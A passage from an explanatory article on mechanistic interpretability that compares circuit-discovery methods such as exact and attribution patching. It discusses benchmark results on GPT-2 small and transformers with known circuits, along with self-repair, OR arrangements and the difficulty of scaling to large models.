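Exact patching measures the effect that attribution patching only estimates, and it did best on GPT-2 small. On the known circuit it did worse than guessing, and far worse than a method that never intervenes and only checks which components' outputs resemble later components' inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave exact patching too few examples, because it is so slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are ablated together, as the AND and OR arrangements illustrate. (Attribution patching has the same limitation, so this can't be the whole reason for the gap.)

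The ranking of replacement values also changed. Counterfactual values gave much better circuits than means or optimal constants on GPT-2 small, but slightly worse ones on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues had expected the advantage on GPT-2 small because they scored those circuits using counterfactual values. A method can therefore do well partly because it uses the same kind of ablation as the test.

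The known-circuit scores come from a single model, and random rankings averaged 0.44 over three runs, not 0.5, so a difference of 0.05 may be due to chance. The score of 0.28 is harder to dismiss, and it at least shows that a method can measure each connection's effect exactly and still fail to find the right connections. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding and using circuits, also warns that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, and reports several checks instead of a single score.

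### From small circuits to large models

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test. They argue that a method that can't find an accurate circuit in a tiny transformer running one simple algorithm won't give a faithful account of a leading language model. The argument is mostly convincing, although a method could fail because of a peculiarity of the benchmark's models, such as their small gradients.

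Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence, because the benchmark leaves out much of what makes large models difficult. Each of its transformers performs one task with one circuit made of whole heads and MLP layers. In a language model, a single head may serve several unrelated tasks, and the relevant unit may be a direction spanning many neurons.

The training method also discourages self-repair. Suppose the researchers swap the main head's activation for its value on another input, and a backup head restores the original answer. The program's answer changes but the transformer's does not, so training penalises the backup head. A method that ablates one component at a time could do very well on such models and still miss the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

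Testing pairs helps only with some of these cases. If any one of three parts is enough for a behaviour, removing any two of them has no effect, and only removing all three reveals that they matter. Each part's Shapley value would be ⅓, but calculating it requires testing the larger combinations. GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers form 12,090 pairs, which are practical to test, but about $9 \times 10^{46}$ combinations of all sizes. For connections in larger models, Mueller and colleagues found even exact patching of one connection at a time too slow to run.

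On large models, researchers must therefore use measures that don't require a known circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for instance, tests the RelP method on Llama 3.1 by measuring how closely the circuits it finds match the full model's behaviour. A good score is evidence that a circuit can reproduce the behaviour on the tested prompts under the chosen ablation. In an OR arrangement, a circuit containing only one of the two parts would score as well as one containing both.

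Researchers could make benchmarks more like large models by building several circuits into the same transformer, as Gupta and colleagues suggest. If some of those circuits had deliberate backups, researchers could also measure how often a method finds parts that seem useless when removed one at a time.
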